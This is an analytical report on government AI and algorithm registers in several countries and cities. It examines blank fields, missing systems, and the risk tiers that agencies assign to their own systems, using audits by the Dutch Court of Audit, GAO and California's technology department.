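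The Dutch Algorithm Register displays a notice wherever an organisation has left a field empty. One entry with such a notice describes a tool that reads biometric data from passports, identity cards and driving licences so that a municipality can confirm a resident's identity. The publisher put the tool in the middle category, "impactful algorithms", and left the field for impact assessments blank. On one page of ten entries last changed in the summer of 2025, the same field was blank for four of the seven "impactful" systems. Ten entries are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that an organisation can declare a system impactful and publish the entry without naming any assessment.

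An assessment may exist even when the register entry leaves it blank. *Lots of room for improvement surrounding the algorithm use in city counsels* (2025), by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, looks at how Dutch cities use algorithms and describes an impact assessment that Utrecht developed itself, covering ethical frameworks as well as the law. Yet Utrecht and another municipality could not supply the documentation within the statutory time limit. When an assessment is missing from the register and cannot readily be obtained by formal request, someone who wants to check a risk tier is in much the same position as if there were none.

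Filled-in fields also had problems in the register's first year. Janssen's 2023 student thesis at Leiden University found that organisations had filled in only 15% of typed fields, which expect a particular kind of value, correctly on average. Much of this is probably a matter of form, such as free text where the register needed a fixed option, and Janssen recommended fixed lists of answers for some text fields. The thesis is too old to describe the register today.

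Germany has no national register, but the federal administration runs a voluntary platform, the Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten ("marketplace of AI possibilities"), which listed 46 systems in use when it opened in January 2025 and 115 in May 2026. Peljto and colleagues turned a published proposal for a German register into a checklist and applied it to this platform and to a second one, which mostly presents research and industry projects. The federal platform has fields for the data protection impact assessment that EU privacy law requires for risky uses of personal data. These fields were blank for every system the researchers analysed, with no reason given, probably because nobody insists on an answer rather than because individual organisations were careless.

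The same platform publishes a risk classification for its systems but gives neither the reasoning nor a link to any supporting document, so readers cannot check it. The second platform publishes no risk information. Peljto and colleagues also used a separate grade, "no access", for points that an outsider cannot judge, such as whether anyone reviews the federal entries before publication. They warn against simply tallying their results, because a missing logo counts as much as a missing rights assessment.

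An entry in Canada's federal AI register, released in November 2025, can look complete and still leave out a great deal. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) read all 409 entries and coded the descriptions using a framework that covers a system's data, the administrative process around it and the discretion left to officials. The coding involved judgement, and the team did not measure how often its members agreed, so the counts of blank or missing items are firmer evidence than the interpretations.

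About a quarter of entries (24.4%) did not specify data practices. Many others used phrases such as "internal documents" or "data from SharePoint", which would count as content in a completion rate but give a reader almost no information. Entries rarely mentioned how staff are trained to use a system. Some acknowledged uncertainty by calling a tool a pilot or an experiment, while others stressed its accuracy and reliability or did not mention possible errors.

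The entry for Fuzzy Search, a Canada Border Services Agency tool, shows how missing information can hinder risk classification. The tool flags travellers and goods as high-risk and draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. The entry gives almost no information on how officers review the flags, so readers cannot tell whether a flag is advice that an officer may ignore or a trigger for mandatory screening. Any test of how far the system influences decisions would depend on the answer. Das and colleagues call the tool high-risk, but that is their own judgement, because according to Das and Guha the Canadian register has no field for risk.

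The Canadian team also found that few entries mention a completed Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which federal policy requires for automated decision systems. They cite a separate tracking project that found published assessments for only 4% of 303 government tools. Neither finding gives a rate of non-compliance, because some tools may not need an assessment. Employees are the intended users of 86% of the systems in the register, and many of these, such as translation and drafting tools, may make no decisions that the policy covers. If each entry had to state whether the policy applies and why, readers could tell exempt systems from those with overdue assessments.

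### City registers

Amsterdam and Helsinki started with very short lists. Wray (2020), in *Helsinki and Amsterdam launch AI registers to detail city systems*, reported that Helsinki's first entries were a library stock system and chatbots that recommended books or answered questions about pregnancy, health and parking. Cath and Jansen (2021), in *Dutch Comfort*, counted five entries in Helsinki and three in Amsterdam. Amsterdam's covered parking control, sorting residents' complaints, and a model that estimated how likely people were to be illegally letting their homes to tourists. Cath and Jansen complained that the listed uses were largely uncontentious, but this seems too generous to the rental model, which helps decide whom the city investigates.

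Their commentary was a reply to the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who had praised the registers within a month of their launch. They feared "ethics theater", visible measures that give an impression of oversight with little substance. They drew on fieldwork in the Netherlands and on gaps in the registers. The lack of welfare entries was notable because automated welfare fraud detection had already led to a court defeat for the Dutch government. The registers also covered only systems that the city itself ran. Amsterdam's listed a camera system that checked whether people kept 1.5 metres apart during the pandemic, but omitted the police's tests of facial recognition in the same places.

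Amsterdam also removed two entries from its register's homepage between January and August 2021, including the one on the distance cameras, though that entry's page stayed online for anyone who knew where to find it. Cath and Jansen could not establish why. If the city had left the entry in place and marked it as ended, with a date, the reason would have been clear.

The Dutch national register now includes welfare enforcement, which partly contradicts an earlier prediction that AI registers were unlikely ever to include the most sensitive uses. One entry describes a system that compares lists of benefit claimants with tax and other records and alerts the municipality to overlaps. Another covers checks for convicted fugitives who are drawing benefits. Amsterdam merged its own register into the national one on 1 January 2025 and now has 69 entries, the most of any municipality. It remains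 unknown whether the national register includes the most contested systems.

Helsinki still runs its own site. City of Helsinki's *Artificial intelligence register lets you see how Helsinki is augmenting services* presents the register as showing all the AI systems the city currently uses. City of Helsinki's *Artificial intelligence systems of Helsinki* lists Urho, a chatbot about outdoor activities, with a note that the service has ended. Keeping a retired system visible with a note is better practice than removing it. However, the register's introductory page, City of Helsinki's *Get to know AI Register*, mentions several AI pilots across the city's departments, and a reader cannot tell whether "all" the systems in use includes pilots.

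Some American cities require reporting by law. New York agencies must report their algorithmic tools every year under a 2021 local law, and the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) reports a record number of agencies and tools for 2025. Better reporting could explain part of that record, as with NASA's sudden jump in the federal inventory. The City and County of San Francisco goes further by requiring vendors as well as departments to answer 22 standard questions for its *San Francisco AI Use Inventory (Chapter 22J)*, which is still preliminary. Asking vendors should help where offices do not know that a product contains AI. In the Netherlands, where publication is still voluntary, Bits of Freedom wants registration of high-impact algorithms to be compulsory.

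### Registration as self-examination

The best defence of registers that outsiders find of little use is that they help the civil servants who fill in the entries. Nieuwenhuizen concludes that Dutch registers are not currently a meaningful tool for transparency but are a "meaningful box-ticking exercise" for public organisations. If nobody in a department can name a system's legal basis, for example, someone has to establish one or ask whether the system should be running.

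Officials describe a similar effect. Lisette Kalshoven, who leads Amsterdam's digital rights and ethics team, told Digital Government that being open about an algorithm pushes an organisation "to stay critical". Suzie Kewal, head of AI and algorithm policy at the Interior Ministry, sees registration as the start of a discussion about safeguards that may lead an organisation to stop using a system. Peljto and colleagues mention six further case studies of Dutch public organisations with similar findings.

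This effect should reduce misclassification caused by confusion about the rules or by not knowing that a product contains AI, because filling in the form gives an office a reason to read the guidance or call the supplier. It does little when an organisation understands the rules but prefers the lower tier.

The evidence for this disciplining effect comes mainly from people involved in registers, and Nieuwenhuizen herself calls it "potential". A firmer test would count the systems that organisations withdrew, changed or moved to another tier while preparing their entries. The blank fields also suggest a limit, because a form makes officials think about a question only if it includes the question and requires an answer. Most registers have no field for risks or appeals, and the published Dutch entry on biometric checks has no answer in the field for impact assessments.

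A related defence is that an entry need not contain everything if it leads to the right documents. *The map is not the territory* (2025), a workshop paper on Rotterdam, proposes treating registers as gateways to information held elsewhere in the organisation. Its example is Avola, a program that turns the legal rules on welfare eligibility into a decision aid for caseworkers. The paper describes Rotterdam's register as too technical for some readers and not technical enough for others, and a gateway could send each group to material it can use. The idea is promising for risk tiers, because a short entry that links to the assessment would be more useful than a long one that doesn't. But it works only if the document exists and the reader can open it, and Utrecht's delay shows that a document can exist while readers still can't open it.

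### Unlisted systems and false answers

Reading a register's entries reveals little about the systems missing from it. Das and colleagues found that Chinook, a tool that Canadian immigration officials use in processing visa, study permit and work permit applications, does not appear in Canada's federal register under that name. They could not tell whether the government had left it out or listed it under another name, and they knew to look for it only because it had caused public controversy. They would not have noticed the absence of a less well-known tool, and many such tools could be missing, since the register has entries from only 42 of more than 200 federal organisations.

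False answers are just as hard to detect. Das and Guha's completion rates don't reveal them, because any reported value counts as content. Vague answers are hard to judge from the outside, since a prudent entry can look the same as an evasive one. Some are vague for good reason. The Dutch competition authority told Digital Government that it describes some algorithms only in broad terms because firms that knew the details could undermine its oversight. Others may be vague for worse reasons. In a presentation on how organisations fill in registers, Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet (2023) listed "gaming the system" as an issue at the review stage before publication.

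A careful reader can sometimes catch a contradiction, such as an entry in the lowest risk category whose description says the system selects people for inspection. But the organisation also writes the description, and one that wanted the low category could leave that detail out. Other errors involve no contradiction. An entry might state that a caseworker makes every decision, which could be formally correct, but if caseworkers follow the system's recommendation in 98 cases out of 100, the system has far more influence than the entry suggests. Case files and system logs would show this, but outside researchers rarely see them, while public auditors can demand them.

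## What public auditors found when they checked AI registers

Public auditors can look for systems missing from a register because they can ask organisations what they use and demand documents. The Dutch audit office compared the national register with its own count of systems. The US audit office mostly compared entries with the reporting instructions, and later came across a system that an agency had never listed.

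### A separate count of Dutch systems

*Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit's survey of AI in the Dutch central government, is the most direct test of register coverage. The auditors chose 70 organisations with a large effect on citizens and businesses, including the police, the tax authority and the benefits agencies. They asked each one to list the AI systems it was using or trying out, and any trials from the previous five years. All 70 replied, although three ministries sent a joint answer. The auditors counted only systems that learn their rules from data, and left out military and national security systems and tools that officials use on their own accounts.

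The organisations named 433 systems. Of these, 167 were being trialled, 141 had ended, 120 were in use and five had an unknown status. Only 22 of the 433, or 5%, appeared in the national Algorithm Register.

That figure makes the register look worse than it was, because not every system had to be in it. Government policy gave organisations until the end of 2025 to publish AI systems that affect people, and many of the 433 were finished experiments or internal tools such as transcription software. The Court of Audit did not break the 22 down by status or risk tier, but assuming that all 22 belonged to a narrower group gives the maximum possible coverage for that group.

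| Group of systems | Number | Highest possible coverage |
|---|---|---|
| All systems named | 433 | 5% |
| In use or on trial | 287 | 8% |
| Directly affecting citizens or businesses, including ended systems | 140 | 16% |
| In use | 120 | 18% |
| In use or on trial, and rated high-risk | 30 | 73% |

Even if the register had needed to cover only systems in use, it would have held fewer than one in five of them. Based on the survey, the register's coverage of high-risk systems, which matters most for risk tiering, could have been anywhere from zero to 73%.

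The survey can also serve as the second sample in a capture-recapture calculation, where the share of surveyed systems that also appear in the register is an estimate of the register's coverage. As with the Norwegian lists, this estimate will be too high if the same diligent officials reported to both the survey and the register. The auditors contacted organisations that had left columns blank, but they did not check whether the lists were correct or complete.

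Some systems missing from the national register may be described publicly elsewhere. The Dutch employee insurance agency (UWV), for example, lists a tool called Maatwerkscan in an algorithm register on its own website. The tool predicts which people are at risk of having no income when their unemployment benefit ends, so that the agency can offer them extra help.

### Tiers without risk assessments

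The auditors also asked organisations which tier of the AI Act they expected each of their systems to fall into. Of the 287 systems in use or on trial, the organisations rated 155 as minimal risk, 60 as limited risk (which carries only transparency duties) and 30 as high-risk, and listed 42 as unknown. They rated two other systems as prohibited and said neither was in use, but in interviews a few organisations admitted they were not certain whether they were using a prohibited system.

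Many of these tiers had no documented assessment behind them. Organisations reported a risk assessment for 132 of the 287 systems (46%). They had made none for 81 and did not know whether one existed for another 74. Even among high-risk systems, a third lacked an assessment. Some organisations said they had no assessment because a trial was still at an early stage or a system used only public information.

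The assessments that did exist were hard to compare because the organisations listed 24 different instruments, most often privacy assessments but also a cloud computing framework and a business case. Some organisations began with a quick scan, and one explained that a low-risk result led to fewer quality requirements. A mistake in the scan could therefore remove the later checks that might have caught it. The auditors did not examine the content of any assessment.

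Three organisations classified their fingerprint-matching systems as minimal, limited and high risk respectively, which raises doubts about the tiers themselves. The auditors pointed out that the organisations may use the systems for different purposes, and that the AI Act classifies the use rather than the technology. This could well account for the gap between minimal and high, because the Act exempts systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity from the high-risk tier. The limited tier is harder to explain, since it mainly concerns systems such as chatbots and generators of artificial content.

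Confusion about the rules probably played a part. One organisation had rated simple systems, and those with no effect outside the organisation, as minimal risk, and advanced image and text processing as limited risk. These ratings depended partly on how sophisticated a system was, which is not a criterion in the Act. The organisation expected some of them to change once it classified its systems properly. Another organisation was discussing a system with people who interpreted the law differently.

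Organisations also seemed to rate systems they had built themselves more strictly. They put 17 of the 115 systems developed entirely in-house (15%) in the high-risk tier, compared with 13 of the other 172 (8%). Bought products may be more mundane, but buyers may also know less about them. One organisation told the auditors that acquiring AI unknowingly was becoming a real possibility.

Ewout Irrgang, vice-president of the Netherlands Court of Audit, warned that "[t]here's an incentive to classify an AI system as minimal risk" and called for some form of oversight and control (*AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes*, English summary). The survey does not show that this incentive changed any answer. The tiers organisations gave the auditors had no legal consequences, so organisations might well choose differently once a high tier brings real duties.

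### The Dutch register after the survey

The Interior Ministry's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), a September letter to parliament, reports that the register held 675 entries on 1 January 2025 and 1,000 by September. The second figure is apparently rounded, since the register's dashboard had already shown 1,034 in July. Das and Guha's data from the summer of 2026 contained 1,507 entries. The register therefore more than doubled in about 18 months, but nobody appears to have repeated the Court of Audit's comparison, so its current coverage is unknown. The total also includes rule-based algorithms that the auditors would not have counted as AI.

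In February 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, which coordinates the supervision of algorithms, concluded that registration was progressing too slowly to give an adequate view of the riskier uses. The government acknowledged this in its reply that August, the Interior Ministry's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025).

Parliament had meanwhile asked every department for a plan to register its "impactful" algorithms. These form category B in the Dutch guidance and affect people or organisations without being high-risk AI (category A). Category C holds algorithms that an organisation publishes for other reasons, and category D those that qualify for an exception. The replies show how many algorithms each body had found, which the register itself does not. The Finance Ministry's *Brief van de Minister en de Staatssecretarissen van Financiën*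 (2025) gave these figures in June 2025:

| Body | Category A | Category B | Entries published, any category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax Administration | 0 | 84 | 35 |
| Customs | 0 | 48 | 48 |
| Benefits office | 0 | 26 | 5 |
| Ministry's policy department | 0 | 8 | 10 |

The four bodies reported a total of 166 impactful algorithms and no high-risk AI systems. That could be correct, because a rule-based check that compares two databases is not AI under the Act, however much it affects people, and the Act's preamble says that systems for the administrative proceedings of tax and customs authorities should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems. The benefits office's zero deserves a closer look, because access to public benefits is one of the Act's listed uses. The letter gives no reasons, so it is unclear whether the office uses no AI for such decisions, relies on an exemption or has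 misread the rules.

Entry counts are also an inexact measure of how many algorithms a register covers. The Tax Administration had dealt with 39 algorithms in 35 entries because it combined some of them. A register with fewer entries than algorithms may still be complete, but an auditor would need to know which entry covers which algorithm.

In the Economic Affairs Ministry's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), a letter from August, most of the ten bodies reported no high-risk systems. Several were still looking, and the ministry's own core department planned to ask again in November. The Netherlands Enterprise Agency is the most telling case. It had published four algorithms before it set up a task force to look for more. The task force identified 38, and the agency published nine of them, including one high-risk system. Readers could not tell from the earlier list how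 many algorithms were missing. The letter also gives two different totals for the agency's published algorithms, ten near the top and 13 further down.

The Defence Ministry (Ministerie van Defensie) also knew of no high-risk systems, but it added that some of its units had not finished their inventories. A count of zero can mean that an organisation searched thoroughly and found nothing, or that it is still searching.

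The justice and asylum ministries had found more. By July, they had published three high-risk systems and had seven left to publish, while 11 impactful algorithms were published and 11 were still to come (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2025). They had published 30% of the high-risk systems they knew about, compared with 50% of the impactful algorithms, which are less risky. The numbers are small, and some high-risk systems may need more preparation before publication. But if the same pattern held across the government, the register would make the government's systems look less risky than they are.

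Counting is harder still when officials are unsure what belongs in a category. In 2025 researchers interviewed public service providers about automated risk selection, the use of software to pick out files for closer review. According to the Interior Ministry's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026), the researchers cautioned that organisations may not recognise all their tools as risk selection, a view the ministry had also reached from its own conversations with providers. One difficulty is telling selection with profiling from selection without it. This distinction also affects the risk tier, because profiling rules out the AI Act's exemption.

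The Interior Ministry has asked the government's internal audit service to study the register's completeness as well as its quality, which may provide a more thorough check. The ministry planned to send the study to parliament in the second quarter of 2026, along with a study of the related guidance. In its September 2025 letter, the ministry argued that complete and correct registration depends on solid supervision, but it saw no need for a legal duty to register for the time being. The audit will measure coverage best if the auditors start from records outside the register, such as a list of an organisation's software, and look for matching entries, because checking only the existing entries can reveal blank fields and errors but not missing systems.

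### American inventories

In its December 2023 report *AI Implementation*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed the federal AI inventories. The report covered 23 large civilian agencies. Twenty had reported a total of 1,241 AI uses for fiscal year 2022, and the other three said they had none.

Only five of the 20 agencies had given comprehensive information on every use: the Social Security Administration, the Office of Personnel Management, the National Science Foundation, and the Departments of Education and Justice. Together they had reported just 19 uses, less than 2% of the total. Good reporting is easier with only a few systems, and every agency with a longer list had made mistakes.

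GAO compared the inventories with the reporting instructions and found several kinds of error:

- Thirteen agencies had left out required information, such as the responsible office or a contact person.
- The stage of development was missing for 346 uses, and for another 151 agencies had written something that was not among the permitted answers. That left 40% of uses without a usable answer. The Department of Veterans Affairs had entered "FDA approved" for one of its uses.
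- Nine agencies had listed 277 research and development uses, which the instructions excluded.
- The State Department had listed 15 uses that it later decided were not AI.
- Four agencies had listed some uses twice.

Some of these errors came from the form. Officials at Veterans Affairs explained that none of the permitted stages fitted their systems and that the form had no "other" option. Officials elsewhere blamed staff mistakes or a different reading of the instructions.

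Unlike missing systems, duplicates and entries that should have been excluded made the inventories too long. Without the 277 research uses, the total would have been 964 at most. Decisions about what to include can greatly change an agency's count. NASA, one of the agencies that included research, had the longest list in 2022, with 390 uses. GAO counted 33 NASA uses for 2023 and 18 for 2024, before the number jumped in 2025 with broader reporting. These figures don't show whether NASA was using more AI or less.

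The public also saw less than the auditors did. Agencies cleared 888 of the 1,241 uses for publication and either withheld the other 353 or did not say whether they could be public. The Department of Energy reported 117 uses and cleared none.

GAO recommended that 15 agencies correct their inventories. The status updates in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), mostly from 2024, show slow progress. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, submitted its 2023 inventory as evidence of improvement, but GAO still found gaps.

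GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that the Department of Homeland Security did not verify whether it had described each use correctly, and that one of the two cybersecurity uses in its inventory was not AI. The department's inspector general found 13 uses that it had documented at least a year late, according to Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts*. Late entries look like new systems in a yearly total unless they include the date when use began.

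### The agency that reported no AI

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which supports small firms with loans and advice, was one of the three agencies that GAO's 2023 review recorded as having reported no AI. In its May 2026 report, *AI in Small Business Contracting*, GAO found that this answer had been wrong.

In 2021 the SBA adopted a machine learning tool to prevent fraud in its pandemic loan programmes. It should have reported the tool, but told GAO it had believed it had no reportable uses from 2021 to 2023. Officials said they had asked about AI only within the office of the chief information officer. They introduced a form for the whole agency in 2024, and an internal list from that year contained 21 uses at various stages.

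The SBA never published that list, although its website had promised an inventory by December 2024. Officials could not explain why, or say whether the agency had sent its inventory to the White House budget office as required. The staff responsible had left, and nobody had documented the key decisions. The agency published its first inventory, which listed seven uses, on 12 March 2026. The deadline had been in late January, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. GAO recommended written procedures and clear responsibilities for reporting, and the SBA agreed.

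Nothing in GAO's account suggests that the SBA hid the fraud tool on purpose. The people who filled in the form never asked the people who used the tool, so the omission looks more like ignorance, which a fine for knowing breaches would not fix. It also shows the weakness of an audit that starts from an agency's own list. The 2023 review found faults in 15 inventories that listed systems, but it could not detect omissions where an agency had no inventory.

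An agency cannot register a system that it does not know its employees are using, and GAO had already seen a related problem with facial recognition. In 2021 it found that most of the federal agencies that employed law enforcement officers and used the technology did not track their staff's use of systems owned by other organisations. It advised 13 agencies to start tracking this use, and ten had done so by November 2023.

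### Targets for identified tools

The British government made its transparency standard compulsory in 2024. The register held few records at first, but it had 125 by April 2026 and 133 that summer. Departments are publishing more, but these counts don't measure what share of their tools they have published.

Governments often measure progress by the share of identified tools that departments have published, which is a much easier target than publishing every tool in use. Suppose a department uses 100 tools, identifies 40 and publishes all 40. It has met its target in full but covered only 40% of its tools. If it then searches harder, identifies 80 and publishes 60, its coverage rises to 60% but its score falls to 75%. A department that wants a good score therefore has a reason to stop looking for more tools.

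Real cases are similar. On the same measure, the SBA would have scored perfectly with an empty inventory, and the Netherlands Enterprise Agency's record looked far better before its task force found 38 algorithms. The Dutch Economic Affairs Ministry set an even weaker target for the end of 2025, which was to publish every high-risk system but only "at least one" impactful algorithm where any existed.

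A better test starts with a list that the department did not write. For Britain, Public Sector Tech Watch provides a rough one. Its records without a confirmed match in the national register are worth checking, but they do not prove omissions. Some may belong to local councils or health bodies that the mandate does not cover, and some may be in the register under another name. An auditor could ask each organisation whether it still uses the tool and, if so, where the record is. The auditor could also check contracts, software licences and payments to suppliers for tools that nobody has publicised.

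People affected by a system could also report missing entries, but only if they know it was used in their case. The Dutch service providers in the risk selection study said their decisions did not mention risk selection, although some were working to change this. Someone whose application went to an inspector because of a risk score therefore has no reason to check whether the register lists the tool.

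Counting every system would not show whether their risk tiers are correct. The Dutch auditors recorded the tiers that organisations reported and did not classify any systems themselves, and the federal inventories that GAO reviewed in 2023 did not yet require a risk label. To test the tiers, an auditor would have to sample systems, look at how officials actually use them and apply the legal test independently.

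## Self-assigned risk tiers compared with a second judgement

A second judgement is a risk tier that someone other than the reporting organisation assigns to the same system. Most available evidence comes from partial substitutes, such as an agency that answers the same question twice or an auditor who repeats a regulator's checks. The clearest case is California, where agencies applied the same legal definition in two successive years and gave different answers.

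### California's first inventory

In the first inventory under Assembly Bill 302, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), 198 of 204 state agencies responded, and none reported a high-risk system.

The news site CalMatters found this surprising because two large agencies had well-known systems that seemed to qualify. The corrections department gives most prisoners a recidivism score, an estimate of how likely they are to reoffend. The Employment Development Department, which pays unemployment benefits, used fraud scores from Thomson Reuters tools when it paused payments to 1.1 million people over the 2020 holidays. The state later confirmed that about 600,000 of those claims were legitimate.

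A recidivism score fits the law's wording closely. The law covers automated systems that produce a score, classification or recommendation to assist decisions about people, and it names criminal justice as a high-risk area. The employment department's "no" is harder to judge because the department refused to tell CalMatters whether it still used the fraud tool.

The California Department of Technology left agencies to interpret the law. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* advises anyone who needs help interpreting it to contact their own legal counsel, although the page also gives worked examples, including a system that recommends whether to approve benefits. Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, told CalMatters that his department knows only what agencies report to it.

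Two researchers, Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson, requested the underlying data. In CalMatters' *Why California's AI transparency law for state government use was destined to fail* (2026), they describe receiving a single spreadsheet with the word "no" beside each agency. An agency's entry would have been the same whether it had examined all of its systems or none of them.

### California's second inventory

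The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory*, released in June 2026, lists eight high-risk systems from four agencies. Six were in use:

| System | Agency | What it influences |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Corrections | Which rehabilitation programmes a prisoner enters |
| California Static Risk Assessment | Corrections | Access to re-entry programmes and the level of parole supervision |
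| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | Corrections | Sanctions for parole violations and discharge from parole |
| Proctorio | State university | Whether staff suspect a student of cheating in an exam |
| Turnitin's AI writing detector | State university | Whether staff suspect a student of submitting AI-written work |
| Thomson Reuters fraud detection | Employment | Whether a claimant must supply more information |

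The other two were a cannabis packaging checker still in development and a job application screening chatbot that the state university had tried and dropped.

The legal definition had not changed since the year before, and some of the systems were old. Johnson reports in *California Admits Using High-Risk AI* that the corrections department had used COMPAS for at least a decade, so the department's first answer was wrong by its own later reading of the law.

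The technology department made two main changes to its procedure. It met with agencies that reported a high-risk system, and it let agencies file a supplemental response after the deadline. In the meetings, it asked whether the system's automated features were switched on, whether the output materially affected people, and in which areas of life. It also asked whether staff used a simple output for immediate decisions or a more complex one as part of a fuller review.

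According to Johnson, the department credited the longer list to this closer examination. That can be only part of the explanation, because the department interviewed only the agencies that had already answered "yes". The interviews could remove systems from the list but could not change another agency's "no" to a "yes". That change must have started with the agencies themselves, perhaps because of the press coverage or the chance to report late. The inventory does not show which systems were reported late.

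Of the 175 agencies that answered, four kept their high-risk reports and six withdrew theirs. The department accepted "no" from the other 165 without interviewing them.

### Corrections or escapes

The six agencies withdrew seven systems, and the technology department agreed each time. It published their reasons, which allow a rough assessment:

| System | Agency's reason | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
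| Two traffic data tools (Transportation) | They inform broad research and affect no individual | Probably a correction |
| SentinelOne (Institute for Regenerative Medicine) | It monitors cybersecurity | Probably a correction, since the law excludes similar tools such as firewalls |
| Legislative Bill Analysis (Finance) | It affects no individual | Probably a correction |
| Avigilon Control Center (Science Center) | Its automated decision features are switched off | Correct as long as they stay off |
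| Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling (Rehabilitation) | It only compiles data, which the law excludes | Unclear |
| Funding Portal (Health Care Access and Information) | It uses no AI, statistical modelling or data analytics to determine eligibility | Unclear |

The Rehabilitation case is the most doubtful. The department helps people with disabilities find work, so a model of its cases could affect who gets help. The word "modeling" in the system's name also suggests more than a compilation of data. The funding portal's exemption depends on how the portal determines eligibility, which an outsider cannot check. The statements for these two systems are also the only ones that do not mention consulting the technology department.

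Most of the withdrawals therefore look like corrections, but one relied on a stricter test than the law's. The transportation department wrote that one of its traffic tools does not "replace or substantially assist" human decisions, whereas the law requires only that a system "assist" them. The word "substantially" makes no difference for a traffic study, but it could remove from the inventory a fraud score that staff weigh alongside other evidence. The technology department's question about "immediate decision making" also goes beyond the law's wording, though the university still reported two tools whose results staff review.

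Omissions are more likely among the 165 unexamined answers. Copeland and Glaberson name two systems they believe agencies should have reported. One is an assessment that has led to cuts in home care for disabled people, and the other predicts the "risk" of patients in Medi-Cal, the state's public health insurance. Nobody appears to have publicly tested either system against the legal definition, so both are candidates for inspection rather than proven omissions.

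The list of high-risk areas could also mislead agencies. The inventory notes that tax is not among the six areas the law names. But the law introduces them with the word "including", which suggests the list is not complete. The technology department also accepted systems for unemployment insurance and cannabis regulation, which are not on the list either. A tax agency that took the list as complete could in good faith omit a score used to select audits.

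### The federal high-impact label

Unlike California's law, the federal rules list categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as face recognition in policing, patient diagnosis and the detection of benefit fraud. An official who disagrees has to document the reasons and notify the agency's chief AI officer, who gives the reasons to the White House budget office on request. Nobody outside the agency has to approve the decision.

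In the budget office's consolidated file for 2025, agencies labelled 445 of 3,611 uses (12.3%) high-impact. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which tabulates that file, and Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) agree on both figures. Brookings puts the rise in total uses since 2024 at 69%, while Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts it at 105%, because the two start from different totals for 2024.

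The count of 445 excludes the 110 uses that agencies exempted from the presumption. AI Analytics warns that searching the file for "high-impact" will wrongly include them.

The label is very unevenly distributed:

| Agency | Uses reported | High-impact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% |
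| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |

Different missions explain some of the gap. NASA's uses are mostly research, and the agency said it had examined three possible high-impact uses and found that none met the criteria. The health department's count of two is harder to explain, since several of the categories presumed to be high-impact concern health care and public benefits. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* reports that the department determined that another 13 uses presumed to be high-impact were not, and did not answer questions about them.

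Homeland Security used the exemption most heavily. Among its active AI uses, FedScoop counted 51 labelled high-impact and 46 that were presumed high-impact but that the department determined were not.

### "A principal basis"

Agencies usually justified these exemptions by saying that the AI's output was not the "principal basis" for a decision. The federal rules presume that a listed use is high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for a decision, but they let an agency rebut the presumption by finding that the use is not a principal basis. The presumption therefore has little force, because the agency has to answer the same question to decide whether it applies.

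Classification also depends heavily on how officials read one phrase. Under the rules, a use is high-impact if its output is "*a* principal basis" for a decision, so a decision can have several principal bases. Just Security, a legal publication, argued that under the same phrase in the Biden administration's rules, an important factor is enough, even if it is not the predominant one. It also found that Homeland Security had applied the phrase narrowly. An official who reads it as "*the* principal basis" can exempt almost any tool whose output a person reviews, even though the rules state that a use can be high-impact with human oversight.

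In 2024 the health department's refugee office listed one of its tools as safety-impacting. The tool processed reports about the safety of children released from the office's care and recommended which ones to handle first. The 2025 inventory has a very similar entry for a tool that extracts data from the reports and checks that they are complete. The entry does not mention prioritising them, and the office determined that the tool was not high-impact. The lower tier may be right if the office dropped the ranking function, but the tool is under-classified if only the description changed. An inspector could find out by watching staff use it.

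A planned health department tool would review essays from applicants for nursing and health service scholarships and "do the first cut at scoring". The department did not presume it to be high-impact. In its guidance, California's technology department classes a similar tool as high-risk. That tool ranks job applications for staff who rely on the ranking. The scholarship tool is still in development, so it is not known how much staff will rely on its scores.

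### Labels that changed

Changes between years offer another partial check. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories by agency and name. Of those with a top-tier label in 2024, 175 kept it and 32 lost it. Eight other uses gained it. The 32 included nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, including tools for triaging threats at FBI field offices. Agencies cited the "principal basis" test for more than half of the downgrades.

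About 15% of matched uses lost the label. Das and colleagues found 16% with a different matching method, so the figure probably does not depend much on how researchers link the entries. But Brookings could match only 207 of the 351 top-tier uses it counted in 2024. Agencies may have retired, renamed or dropped the others.

Agencies made further changes around 3 April 2026, the deadline to add the required safeguards to high-impact uses or discontinue those uses. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Environmental Protection Agency removed the high-impact label from a records management system, and that the Energy Department removed it from two Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Veterans Affairs kept the label on four uses but changed their status from deployed to retired or pre-deployment, which also exempted them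 from the safeguards.

The timing suggests that agencies were avoiding the safeguards but does not prove it, because a deadline also prompts officials to read the definition carefully. Copilot is a general office assistant, so the original label may well have been too high. The Energy Department also listed a safeguard waiver for a use it had labelled not high-impact, which looks more like confusion than strategy because such a use needs no waiver.

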